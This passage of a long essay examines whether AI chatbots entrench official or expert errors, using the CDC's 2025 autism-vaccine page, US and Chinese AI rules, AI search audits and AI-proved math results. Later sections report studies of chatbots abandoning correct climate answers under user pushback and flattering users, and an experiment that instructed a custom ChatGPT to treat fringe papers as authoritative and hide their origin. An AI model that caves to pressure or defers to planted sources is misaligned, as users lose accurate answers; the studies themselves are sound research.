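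### Does the new wording have a point?

The department's central claim is literally true, since no study can rule out every possible effect, but studies can show that any effect must be very small. A 2019 Danish study followed about 657,000 children and found autism slightly less common among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The upper limit of its 95 per cent confidence interval was an increase in risk of about 2 per cent.

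The page also objects that seven vaccines given in the first year of life lack studies showing that they don't cause autism. FactCheck.org examined this objection in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. Researchers haven't tested every vaccine individually, but they have tested the suspected causes, including a mercury-based preservative, aluminium, and the number of proteins and sugars children receive from vaccines, and found no link between any of these and autism.

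The CDC cites a 2014 study that compared national trends in autism with trends in the aluminium content of the vaccine schedule. This is weak evidence, because many other things changed over the same years. A Danish study from July 2025 used the records of more than 1.2 million individual children and found no association. The CDC picked out two of the Danish study's supplementary results, one of which showed a higher risk for one diagnosis in part of the period. But the researchers made over 540 secondary comparisons. If aluminium had no effect, about 27 would still look statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

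The American Academy of Pediatrics responded that researchers in seven countries had conducted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, involving over 5.6 million people, and had found no link. The Transmitter reported that the Coalition of Autism Scientists and the Autism Science Foundation also objected. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, welcomed the change as "the biggest health reversal of our lifetime".

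### What has happened since

The CDC revised its autism statement again in 2026, and Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee for director, Erica Schwartz. But Funk (2026) reported in July, in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, that the page still described the old claim as not evidence-based. The Senate confirmed Schwartz on 5 August (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director*, 2026).

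Five days later, President Trump ordered the government to recommend fewer vaccines for children. The order doesn't directly mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in cases. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, report that Kennedy's research programme had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link.

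Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians had stopped sending families to the CDC for advice, and that some were writing their own. They could do this because each was free to decide that the agency was no longer reliable. A chatbot with a fixed list of authorities would keep following the CDC until someone at the company changed the list.

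### Three rules on the day after

Suppose a parent had asked three chatbots on 20 November 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, and each followed a different rule.

The chatbot that followed the agency would probably have replied that a link was possible. But the page contradicted its own heading, and Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) notes that other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still reported no link, so the answer would have depended on which page the search found first. A chatbot that didn't search would have given the CDC's old position, because its training had ended before the change.

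The chatbot that followed the worldwide expert consensus would have said there was no link. A single government can't easily change that answer, because specialists and health agencies in many countries would also have to change their minds. The WHO has since reviewed research published through 2025 and again found that the most rigorous studies don't support a link.

The chatbot that weighed the studies would also have said there was no link, but it could have explained to the parent that the evidence is strongest for the MMR vaccine and less direct for some of the others considered individually. This would have helped a parent who had read the CDC's page, because it addresses the page's argument instead of just contradicting it.

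The rules produce different results in the older cases:

| Question | Follow the agency | Follow the expert consensus | Weigh the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes ulcers? (1985) | Acid | Acid | Bacteria are a serious possibility |
| Does HIV cause AIDS? (South Africa, 2000) | In doubt | Yes | Yes |
| Should infants at risk avoid peanuts? (UK, 2005) | Yes | Probably yes | No trial supports it |
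| Is COVID-19 airborne? (April 2020) | No, according to the WHO | Specialists disagree | Quite possibly |
| Do vaccines cause autism? (20 November 2025) | Possibly | No | No |

Following the agency does worst here, partly because these cases are famous for official mistakes. In ordinary cases all three rules would usually agree. The last column is also easy to fill in with hindsight. In 1985 a model would have had to take a few papers about bacteria seriously when thousands of others discussed acid.

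Weighing the studies is the rule closest to Anthropic's stated policy for Claude, but it only works if the model can weigh them well. The CDC also claims on its page to weigh studies, so a model that accepted the agency's selection of results would follow the CDC while appearing to judge for itself.

Responding slowly when an institution changes its position protects users from sudden political changes but also delays good corrections. A chatbot would have been right to ignore the CDC's new page because millions of older documents contradicted it, but the same approach would have led it to wrongly ignore the new peanut advice after the LEAP trial. To distinguish the two cases, it would need to consider why the institution changed its position. The LEAP trial supported the new peanut advice, while the CDC changed its page without any comparable new evidence and without consulting its scientists.

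### Falsehoods that look official

Models may favour official sources even if no one tells them to. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York showed 20 models medical falsehoods in different kinds of text. The models accepted about 47 per cent of the falsehoods in realistic hospital discharge notes, but only about 9 per cent of those in Reddit posts.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of appearance. The researchers inserted a made-up recommendation into each hospital note, whereas the Reddit posts contained common health myths, which models had likely seen refuted during training. But the earlier experiment kept the claims the same, and models still followed a wrong answer more often when a senior expert endorsed it.

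Removing an agency from a developer's list therefore might not stop a model from treating it as authoritative. If a search returns the agency's page, the model may still defer to it because of how it looks. Researchers could measure this by giving models the CDC's new text under different letterheads, such as those of the CDC, a foreign health ministry and a personal blog, and comparing the answers.

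### What governments can require

The CDC case required no law about AI, but governments can also pressure developers directly. The United States and China do so in very different ways.

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful, which includes prioritizing scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They should also be ideologically neutral, and the order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology that developers must not build into a model's answers. A company that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its system.

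The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies largely on disclosure. Companies have to provide documents about how their models work and how people may use them, and give users a way to report bad answers.

Supporters of the order can point to a real failure it cites, in which an AI system changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, when users asked for pictures of them. They also argue that any customer may specify what it wants to buy, and that the order doesn't apply to private sales. Critics reply that an order isn't neutral if it names one side's ideas as dogma. They also worry that companies will change their models for everyone, because maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two.

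The order does not require a model to agree with the CDC. But an official could argue that an unqualified "no" to the question of whether vaccines cause autism fails to acknowledge uncertainty, and cite the CDC's page as proof of that uncertainty. Control of an agency could therefore give the government more influence over the models it buys, even though both principles sound reasonable.

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. An accompanying technical standard, which became a recommended national standard in November 2025, sets out how developers should test their models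 on lists of questions. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list it is meant to refuse, and at most 5 per cent of those on a list it is meant to answer.

Defenders of the Chinese rules say that a service used by millions can spread false or dangerous content quickly, and that developers need to know what the state expects. The rules exempt research and internal use, and the 5 per cent limit discourages companies from refusing everything remotely sensitive. Critics mainly object that the state itself decides what counts as a threat to it. If the government is wrong about its own history or policies, a model that complies with the rules can't help people discover the error.

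The American order is a much weaker form of control than the Chinese terms, because an American company can refuse the federal terms and still sell to everyone else, while a company that refuses the Chinese terms can't legally offer its service to the public in China. How weak the American order is depends on how much a company needs government contracts.

### When a standard of truth goes wrong

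Independent bodies might do better than governments at judging whether AI systems tell the truth. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed standards against "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Some bodies would certify systems before release, and others would rule on complaints about particular statements.

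Evans and colleagues also describe how a political group could get sympathetic judges appointed, and those judges could declare a disputed claim false. Later judges might follow that ruling as a precedent, or evaluators might choose AI systems that passed under the earlier judges to help them. The ruling could then survive long after the people who made it have left. The same thing can happen without any plot if evaluators keep repeating what they once thought was true, which Evans and colleagues call ossification.

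They suggest three main safeguards:

- **Caveated dissent:** AI systems may express almost any view, provided they show suitable doubt. They could even say that the Earth seems flat to them, as long as they add that almost every scientist disagrees.
- **Evidence over precedent:** Evaluators treat many rulings as provisional and keep reviewing them. If a claim they punished turns out to be true, they could reverse the penalty.
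- **Several evaluating bodies:** No single body decides what counts as true.

A rule that lets AI systems dissent if they add a caveat would have allowed one to suggest in 1985 that bacteria cause ulcers. But the rule gives developers no reason to have their systems mention dissenting views. Evans and colleagues point out that caveats annoy users, and a company that fears a penalty will find it safest to repeat the consensus without them. The rule therefore does little for users who never hear of the disagreement.

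Relying on evidence would also have exposed the CDC's use of the Data Quality Act, because the department would have had to show which new studies justified the change. This approach works only if the evaluators are independent of the department. It also becomes harder when AI systems exceed their evaluators' knowledge. If a model's output correctly contradicts the experts and the evaluators can't verify it, they must either penalise a true statement or accept it on trust.

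Several bodies are safer than one only under certain rules. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under political control. If two must agree before a ruling counts, the chance that politically controlled bodies can decide the ruling is about 3 per cent. But if any one of them can punish a developer, the chance that at least one body with that power is politically controlled is about 27 per cent. And if the same president appoints the heads of all three, their chances aren't independent and the benefit of having three may disappear.

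Evans and colleagues recognise that having more bodies creates more chances for one to be captured. They suggest decentralised systems as an alternative, modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, where a group would have to influence many scattered people to gain control. They say they haven't worked out which kind of institution would be best.

### Is the right consensus any easier to find than the truth?

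The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* casts doubt on whether deferring to experts avoids the problem at all. It first points out that checking a misinformation filter is circular, because developers need to know that the claims it flags are false, but they were relying on the filter to identify false claims.

Developers might escape the circle by checking the filter against expert consensus. The paper objects that somebody must then choose which consensus to use, and argues that the right choice is "not significantly easier to know" than the truth. It considers several ways of choosing:

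- They could require unanimity, but honest experts make mistakes and disagree, so apparent unanimity may mean that someone has left out the dissenters. Experts may also agree for practical reasons, to get a decision made, while keeping their doubts.
- They could use only facts that will almost certainly never change, such as that the Sun is a star. Those facts are reliable, but few of them matter in politics, and a filter that gets them right may still fail on harder questions.
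- They could accept a large majority, but a count of experts doesn't show how good their reasons are.
- They could rely on research about research quality. The paper argues that general tests of quality, such as whether other teams can repeat a result, can undervalue good work done for a particular purpose or with limited means.

The autism case is a counterexample to the strongest version of this argument, because the consensus was right and easy to find. A reader with no training in epidemiology could have found out in an afternoon that paediatricians, autism researchers and health agencies abroad all disagreed with the CDC, and that the agency's own scientists had played no part in the change. Judging the 40 studies would have taken far longer.

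The argument is stronger for COVID-19 in April 2020, when choosing whether to trust infection-control doctors or aerosol scientists more or less determined one's answer on whether the virus was airborne.

The case of ulcers shows a weakness in how the paper words its claim. In 1980 anyone could have found out that specialists blamed acid, but hardly anyone could have known that they were wrong. The "right" consensus is often easy to find if it means the one experts actually hold, but if it must also be true, finding it is as hard as finding the truth, and the claim is not very informative. A developer can usually establish what experts think, but can't use the same method to check whether they are right.

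Developers can test a method of choosing authorities on once-open questions that later evidence settled, such as whether a common treatment would hold up in a large trial. If professional societies had been right more often than government agencies, that would be a reason to prefer the societies on similar questions today. The test would be an imperfect guide, because the questions that get settled tend to be the easier ones, and an agency with a good record can come under new leadership.

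The paper's answer is to leave the task to many human intermediaries who pass on expert knowledge and criticise one another, with AI as only one source among them. The paediatricians who wrote their own vaccine advice in 2026 did roughly this. Their advice gave families another source when the agency failed, but parents then had to decide which of two conflicting sets of advice to believe.

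## Is AI deference worse than search engines, news media or misinformation?

Doctors blamed ulcers on acid for decades before AI chatbots existed. They had learned this from textbooks, and a journalist who asked a specialist would have heard the same thing. Sceptics of the entrenchment argument can use cases like this to argue that chatbots are to blame only for harm beyond what other sources would have caused. People who don't ask a chatbot about a contested question will probably use a search engine, read a newspaper or ask a friend. Sceptics can also argue that falsehood is a bigger problem than deference, that chatbots give in to users too easily to entrench anything, and that people have often panicked about new media.

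### What readers can see

Newspapers, textbooks and search rankings all concentrated attention long before chatbots did. In the 1970s, most Americans who watched national television news got it from three networks. The older sources differ from chatbots in several ways that matter to a dissenter:

| Source | What the user sees | Disagreement | Same for everyone? | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
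| Newspaper or broadcast | One story quoting a few people | Often visible, sometimes exaggerated | Yes | Hardly possible |
| Textbook | One main account | Mostly left out | Yes | Only with a teacher's help |
| Search engine | A page of links | Visible to people who open several | Mostly | Requires a new search |
| Chatbot | One answer, sometimes with links | Depends on the answer | No | Immediate |

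The chatbot's clearest advantage is that users can ask it follow-up questions. A newspaper reader in 1985 had no easy way to find out who disagreed with the acid theory, but a chatbot user can ask, provided they suspect that someone disagrees.

Chatbots can consult at least as many sources as a search engine lists. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google and the chatbot Gemini in December 2025. Google's ordinary first page listed 8.75 sources on average. Gemini cited 9.68, and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google often puts above its results, cited 9.24. However, an Overview displays only three of its sources until the user clicks for more.

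*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a Pew analysis in which Americans clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent when it didn't. Summaries may appear more often for questions that need no further reading, so they may not have caused the whole difference. The paper also cites an experiment in which links made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were wrong, so links can reassure readers who never open them.

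Researchers disagree about whether AI search favours well-known websites. In Grossman's study, 53 per cent of the top-ranked sources in Google's ordinary results came from the 1,000 most popular sites, compared with 40 per cent of those in AI Overviews. Aral and colleagues collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries and found that AI search cited the most popular sites more, and obscure sites less, than ordinary search did. They also found that the text of AI answers was less varied. The two teams used different queries and measures of popularity, which may explain the conflicting results. Several links can also lead to much the same websites. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that Baidu's Chinese overviews drew on a considerably more concentrated set of websites than Google's.

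Contrary to critics' expectations, Google's AI search doesn't seem to favour official pages more than ordinary search does. Grossman's team found that AI search was less likely to cite government and educational institutions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical questions, where Overviews cited commercial health publishers more. But a commercial health site may well repeat official advice, so the user would get the institutional position without seeing where it came from.

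AI answers can also hide disagreement that a list of links would leave visible. In the same study by Grossman and colleagues, a third of the Overviews on debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, opened with a yes or a no. Gemini did this in only 5.6 per cent of its answers, so the problem depends partly on how the system is designed. Some of the Overviews may have covered both sides further down, but many readers will not read that far.

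*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) examined Reddit Answers, a tool that turns discussion threads on the website Reddit into a single summary with quotations. The researchers asked it 10,000 questions, three times each. It strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, and favoured formal instructions over personal experience, so a comment saying that a standard treatment hadn't worked for the writer would be less likely to appear. The researchers didn't measure whether minority opinions appeared in the summaries, but a tool that picks prominent comments will tend to pass over unpopular ones.

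Personalisation should weaken any entrenchment by making answers less uniform, but it also makes errors harder for outsiders to spot. A scientist who sees a mistake on a front page knows what every other reader saw and can write to the editor, but can't do this with other people's private chatbot conversations. Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) describes the campaign group's tests of chatbots with invented users. According to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025), Grok gave climate denial content to a user who appeared to be anti-science, and answers varied widely with the information the chatbots had about the person asking.

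*Answer Bubbles* (2026) finds that AI search systems differ sharply from one another in the sources they cite and in how they frame their answers. This is somewhat reassuring given the evidence that leading models make similar mistakes, but two systems can cite different pages and still reach the same wrong conclusion.

A chatbot therefore probably gives a curious user a better chance of finding the dissenters than a textbook or a television bulletin does. It compares less well with search, because people who ask one question and stop are likely to see less of the dispute. Wright and colleagues found fewer distinct claims in every model's answers than in Google's results.

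### Platforms that deleted dissent

Some earlier intermediaries banned views, which goes further than omitting them. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health bodies, Facebook announced that it would remove posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made or manufactured. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental lab release and a natural origin were both still viable. On 26 May, President Biden told the intelligence agencies to redouble their work on the question, and Facebook lifted the ban the same day.

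No decisive evidence appeared in those three and a half months, but prominent people began to say the question was open. The ban didn't strictly cover every version of the laboratory theory, since a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory, but many users can't have known which versions it covered. The case shows Facebook treating an open question as closed because health authorities did. Scientists still disagreed about the virus's origin years later, so the case doesn't show that Facebook suppressed the truth.

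YouTube wrote deference into its rules more directly. From May 2020 it banned videos that contradicted medical information about COVID-19 from the WHO or local health authorities, including information about how the virus spread. As written, the ban covered the aerosol scientists' argument while the WHO still rejected it, although YouTube's examples were much cruder, such as the claim that COVID-19 is not contagious. In April 2021 YouTube removed a recording in which Florida's governor and several scientists argued that children did not need masks. One of the scientists, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford University, later became director of the US National Institutes of Health. YouTube had dropped the last of its separate COVID-19 rules by the end of 2024.

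A chatbot that leaves out a dissenting view suppresses it less severely than a platform that removes posts, because the dissenter's post stays online. But Facebook and YouTube published their rules for removing posts, people whose posts were removed could complain, and journalists could report the complaints. By contrast, a scientist isn't told when a chatbot leaves their theory out of its answers.

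Companies also make undisclosed decisions about AI answers. Aral and colleagues ran identical queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of COVID-19 queries with an AI Overview rose from 1 to 66 per cent. The COVID-19 answers included references only half the time, compared with 92 per cent for other topics. The researchers link the rise to President Trump's order of January 2025 against government pressure on platforms, but Google may simply have decided that the system was ready. The Supreme Court did not decide whether such government pressure is lawful in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), because it ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing, although the researchers say it largely upheld the government's right to intervene.

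### Falsehood is the more common failure

Most claims that experts reject are wrong. Suppose experts are right about 49 of every 50 claims they reject. A chatbot that always sides with them makes one mistake in 50. If it sided with the dissenters at random half the time, it would make about 25. On this view, the priority should be to get chatbots to follow experts more reliably.

The best-known evidence for that is a test by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, published in *BMJ Open* in 2026. In February 2025 they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each subject rated the answers. An answer counted as "problematic" if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The raters also looked for false balance, meaning answers that presented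 scientific and unscientific claims as equals. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, reports that 30 per cent of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20 per cent highly so. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

Those figures overstate the problem for someone using a chatbot today. The researchers worded their questions to push the models towards bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate. They also tested old models, which Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists as ChatGPT 3.5 (from 2022), Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a newer test, using ordinary questions about a wrist injury, in which 8 of 44 answers contained errors. All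 eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash rather than ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and none met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. A wrist injury attracts much less misinformation than vaccines do, so the two error rates aren't comparable.

Even a low error rate affects many people. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice.

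According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Health agencies publish a great deal about vaccines and cancer and largely agree, whereas nutrition has less agreement and far more commercial advice. One of the sports questions was whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon, which no expert can answer with certainty. We would expect these results if chatbots follow the consensus where it is clear and widely published, and repeat whatever is common elsewhere.

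The sceptics are almost certainly right about which kind of error is more common. A patient who asks a chatbot about a diet is more likely to get an error that any dietitian would correct than one that the whole profession shares. But the first kind is easier to fix, and it is the only kind that the *BMJ Open* test could detect, because that test, like the exam-style tests of models, marked answers against the scientific consensus.

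Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, show how easily someone can deliberately make a chatbot contradict the consensus. For each of two physics subjects, gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant (a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces), they picked ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts alternative theories. They uploaded the papers to a custom version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1 and instructed it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and they didn't have to retrain the model.

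Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the altered version 1.4. According to the altered version, for example, the LIGO observatory had detected real signals, but they were not ripples in spacetime. The paper's non-physicist authors said they could not have told the good answers from the bad without help.

The researchers set this up deliberately and see no reason to think that anyone would currently come across such a chatbot. Ordinary ChatGPT stayed close to the physicists' view, which the researchers attribute to the dominance of mainstream science in online technical writing. The experiment doesn't really favour the sceptics, though, because the altered chatbot went wrong by deferring to the sources it had been told to trust. Someone could use the same method to make it follow a government agency,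 and it would then repeat the agency's mistakes just as fluently. A model that accepts a source's authority without weighing its evidence can repeat entrenched official errors as well as fringe science.

### Chatbots that give in

A chatbot that drops the consensus as soon as a user objects seems unlikely to entrench it. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which UNESCO and University College London published in November 2026, suggests that chatbots often do this. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that the study covered up to 33 models, nine datasets and 13 languages. In the part on pressure, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting made-up evidence.

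Every model gave up some correct answers, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the researchers got some models to endorse claims including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. But if the models started near 90 per cent accuracy, roughly what the best models scored on textbook questions, they kept well over half of their correct answers under full pressure.

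Giving in could help dissenters if models did it for good reasons, but most of the changes came before the researchers had offered any reason. A dissenter with strong evidence may therefore have little advantage over someone who just says "I don't think that's right".

A model's agreement is informative only if the model accepts correct objections more often than mistaken ones. Suppose one objection in five is correct. If a model accepts 30 per cent of objections whatever their merit, only one in five of those it accepts is correct, the same share as among all objections. If it instead accepted 60 per cent of the correct objections and 10 per cent of the mistaken ones, 60 per cent of those it accepted would be correct. The researchers in the UNESCO study challenged only correct answers, so they measured only how often models accept mistaken objections. They could measure how often models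 accept correct ones by finding questions that the models get wrong and offering the real evidence.

Some evidence suggests that models would struggle to tell the difference. Recognising a dissenter who is right requires judging whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The best models did this correctly only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 88 to 96 per cent for the textbook questions.

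When a user gets an AI system to change its answer, the change also applies only within that conversation. Nalven (2026) describes this from a dissenter's perspective in *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change*, an essay on the blog of the climate scientist Judith Curry. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT and Gemini 3.0 all moved towards what Nalven calls climate realism once Nalven supplied alternative sources, but Nalven complains that the change would not last in any of them. Whatever the merits of Nalven's position, the next person who asks an ordinary question will get the usual answer.

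So sycophancy and entrenchment can coexist. People with no prior view hear the consensus and have no reason to object, while people who already doubt it can get the chatbot to agree with them. Neither group learns much about the other's reasons, and the doubters may also lose a useful critic. According to Science Media Centre Spain, a study of 11 models in *Science* found that they often flattered users and that this could make people less self-critical. Marshall experimented on himself in response to his colleagues' objections, and a chatbot's agreement in 1983 would not have taught him anything or convinced anyone else.

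### Earlier alarms

Fears about new media have often been exaggerated. In 1938, American newspapers reported that a radio play about a Martian invasion had caused mass panic, but historians have since found that few people heard it and fewer still panicked. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that three fears about AI were also exaggerated: that it would produce more misinformation, make misinformation more convincing, and tailor it to each reader.

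Their main reply was that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Plenty was already online, but most people saw little of it because they weren't looking for it, so producing more would change little. People could already make convincing fakes with older tools, but often didn't bother because crude ones worked well enough. There was also little evidence that tailoring messages makes them much more persuasive.

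The point about tailoring has held up fairly well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising arguments added much less to a model's persuasiveness than its training and instructions did. But their experiments showed that a short conversation with an AI can shift political opinions by several points, which nobody had shown on that scale by 2023.

People also now see AI answers without choosing to. When Aral and colleagues ran their queries in 2024, Google showed AI Overviews in seven countries. A year later it showed them in 229. In the United States, the share of queries with an Overview rose from 42 to 67 per cent over the same period. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote earlier, when using an AI system still mostly meant opening a chatbot.

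Their argument about demand also applies less well to expert errors than to misinformation. Most people avoid misinformation by sticking to mainstream sources, but those sources are where experts' mistakes appear. In 2005, British parents who looked for reliable advice on peanuts were more likely to find the wrong answer than parents who never looked.

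## Could AI correct expert errors faster than it entrenches them?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved that specialists had guessed wrong about several well-known questions in computer science. If AI could do the same in medicine or economics, expert errors might end sooner than they used to, even if chatbots repeated them in the meantime. So far, the clear successes have come from fields where people can check an answer without relying on expert opinion.

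### Guesses that turned out wrong

Matrix multiplication combines two square tables of numbers into a third. For tables with n rows and n columns, the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. It can't fall below 2, because the answer has n² entries and any method must produce all of them. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

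The true exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI published an AI-generated method that reaches it in October 2026, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can do better. The proof shows that a faster method could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. For tables with 1,000 rows, n³ is a billion, n^2.25 is about 5.6 million and n² is a million. These figures leave out constant factors, and the result won't change practical computing.

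Multiplying whole numbers has a similar history. The method children learn at school takes about n² steps for numbers with n digits. *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026) reports that mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest method, until a 23-year-old found a faster one in 1960. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the number of steps to about n log n. The French research organisation CNRS described the remaining challenge as proving that no faster method exists.

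No one can prove that n log n is the best possible running time for integer multiplication, because OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous" because specialists widely believed that n log n was optimal. The improvement is less than one part in a trillion for numbers with a billion digits, ignoring constant factors, based on the running time that the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives in *The Mathocalypse*.

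Aaronson describes another surprise. In 2007, he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on quantum bits if it could consult the right table of yes-or-no answers. Most specialists expected the answer to be no, but it is yes.

These surprises were a minority of the results in OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 problems. Harvey remarks that most of the other results he found astonishing were at least expected to be true, so the release also confirmed many expert guesses.

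The experts also knew they were guessing. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives reasons for several similar beliefs. One is that many people have looked for a faster method and failed, which Gasarch says is not mathematical evidence. Experts also judge by whether a number looks neat. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts that Gasarch thought 2.37117, the record exponent in August 2026, was too ugly to be final. Gasarch thought 2.25 might be final, but it had never occurred to Gasarch that anyone would prove it.

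A chatbot could therefore have repeated the consensus in September 2026 without misleading anyone, by saying that the exponent was unknown, that the best method gave about 2.371, and that many researchers expected 2. By contrast, neither the doctors who blamed ulcers on acid nor their textbooks presented that explanation as a guess.

### How a proof gets past the experts

OpenAI released the matrix result with a version of the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against a few basic axioms. A sceptic can check the result without following the 111-page manuscript, by reading the short file that states the theorem, confirming that the statement matches the claimed result, and running the checker. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that someone outside OpenAI has already done this for a related result on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal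 into its frequencies.

This let OpenAI establish results before experts understood them. One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which many specialists had doubted. It concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson the paper was so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Reviewers would probably have rejected such a manuscript from an unknown author, but this one came with a Lean certificate.

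Reputation still affected which results people examined. Harvey decided to take the multiplication paper seriously because OpenAI had done serious work before. An unknown mathematician who posted the same bound might have waited much longer for a reader.

Results without a Lean proof are more likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three such manuscripts in October because of a sign error. But a mathematical error is relatively easy to expose once somebody looks for it, and experts can rebuild a correct result for themselves. Several researchers soon found their own proofs of the faster matrix method, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026), a human-written explanation, was available by 27 October.

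### Mistakes in the physicists' answers

An AI system can also catch experts' mistakes by calculating. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, such as the rate at which a hypothetical particle turns into light inside a solid.

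GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. After checking with the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found that the specialists' solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra's answer was right in every case.

If the researchers had trusted their answer key, they would have penalised the model for being right. Tests written by experts have this weakness. The researchers found the errors because someone could redo the calculation. They could still have missed a mistake that Astra and the specialist both made, for instance by relying on the same faulty formula.

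The published record can mislead weaker models even when the answer can be checked. One problem required physicists to adapt a paper about five-dimensional space to four dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

The specialists' errors were also individual slips, which a field can correct without changing any shared belief. Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late in research, after someone has proposed a theory and chosen a question. In their experience, AI agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, though they haven't measured this. By October 2026, agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Developing the bacterial theory of ulcers required someone to pursue a question that almost everybody had dropped, and an AI's success on set problems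 is poor evidence that it can do the same.

### Where checking takes years

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When the researchers ran their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers but may have missed a good idea.

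Many medical questions have a definite answer, but finding it takes years. The LEAP researchers had to wait until the children turned five to compare allergy rates, and better analysis in 2006 could not have shortened that wait. Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials limit how quickly AI can improve medicine, and want researchers to study whether testing could be made faster, for example by simulating part of it on computers.

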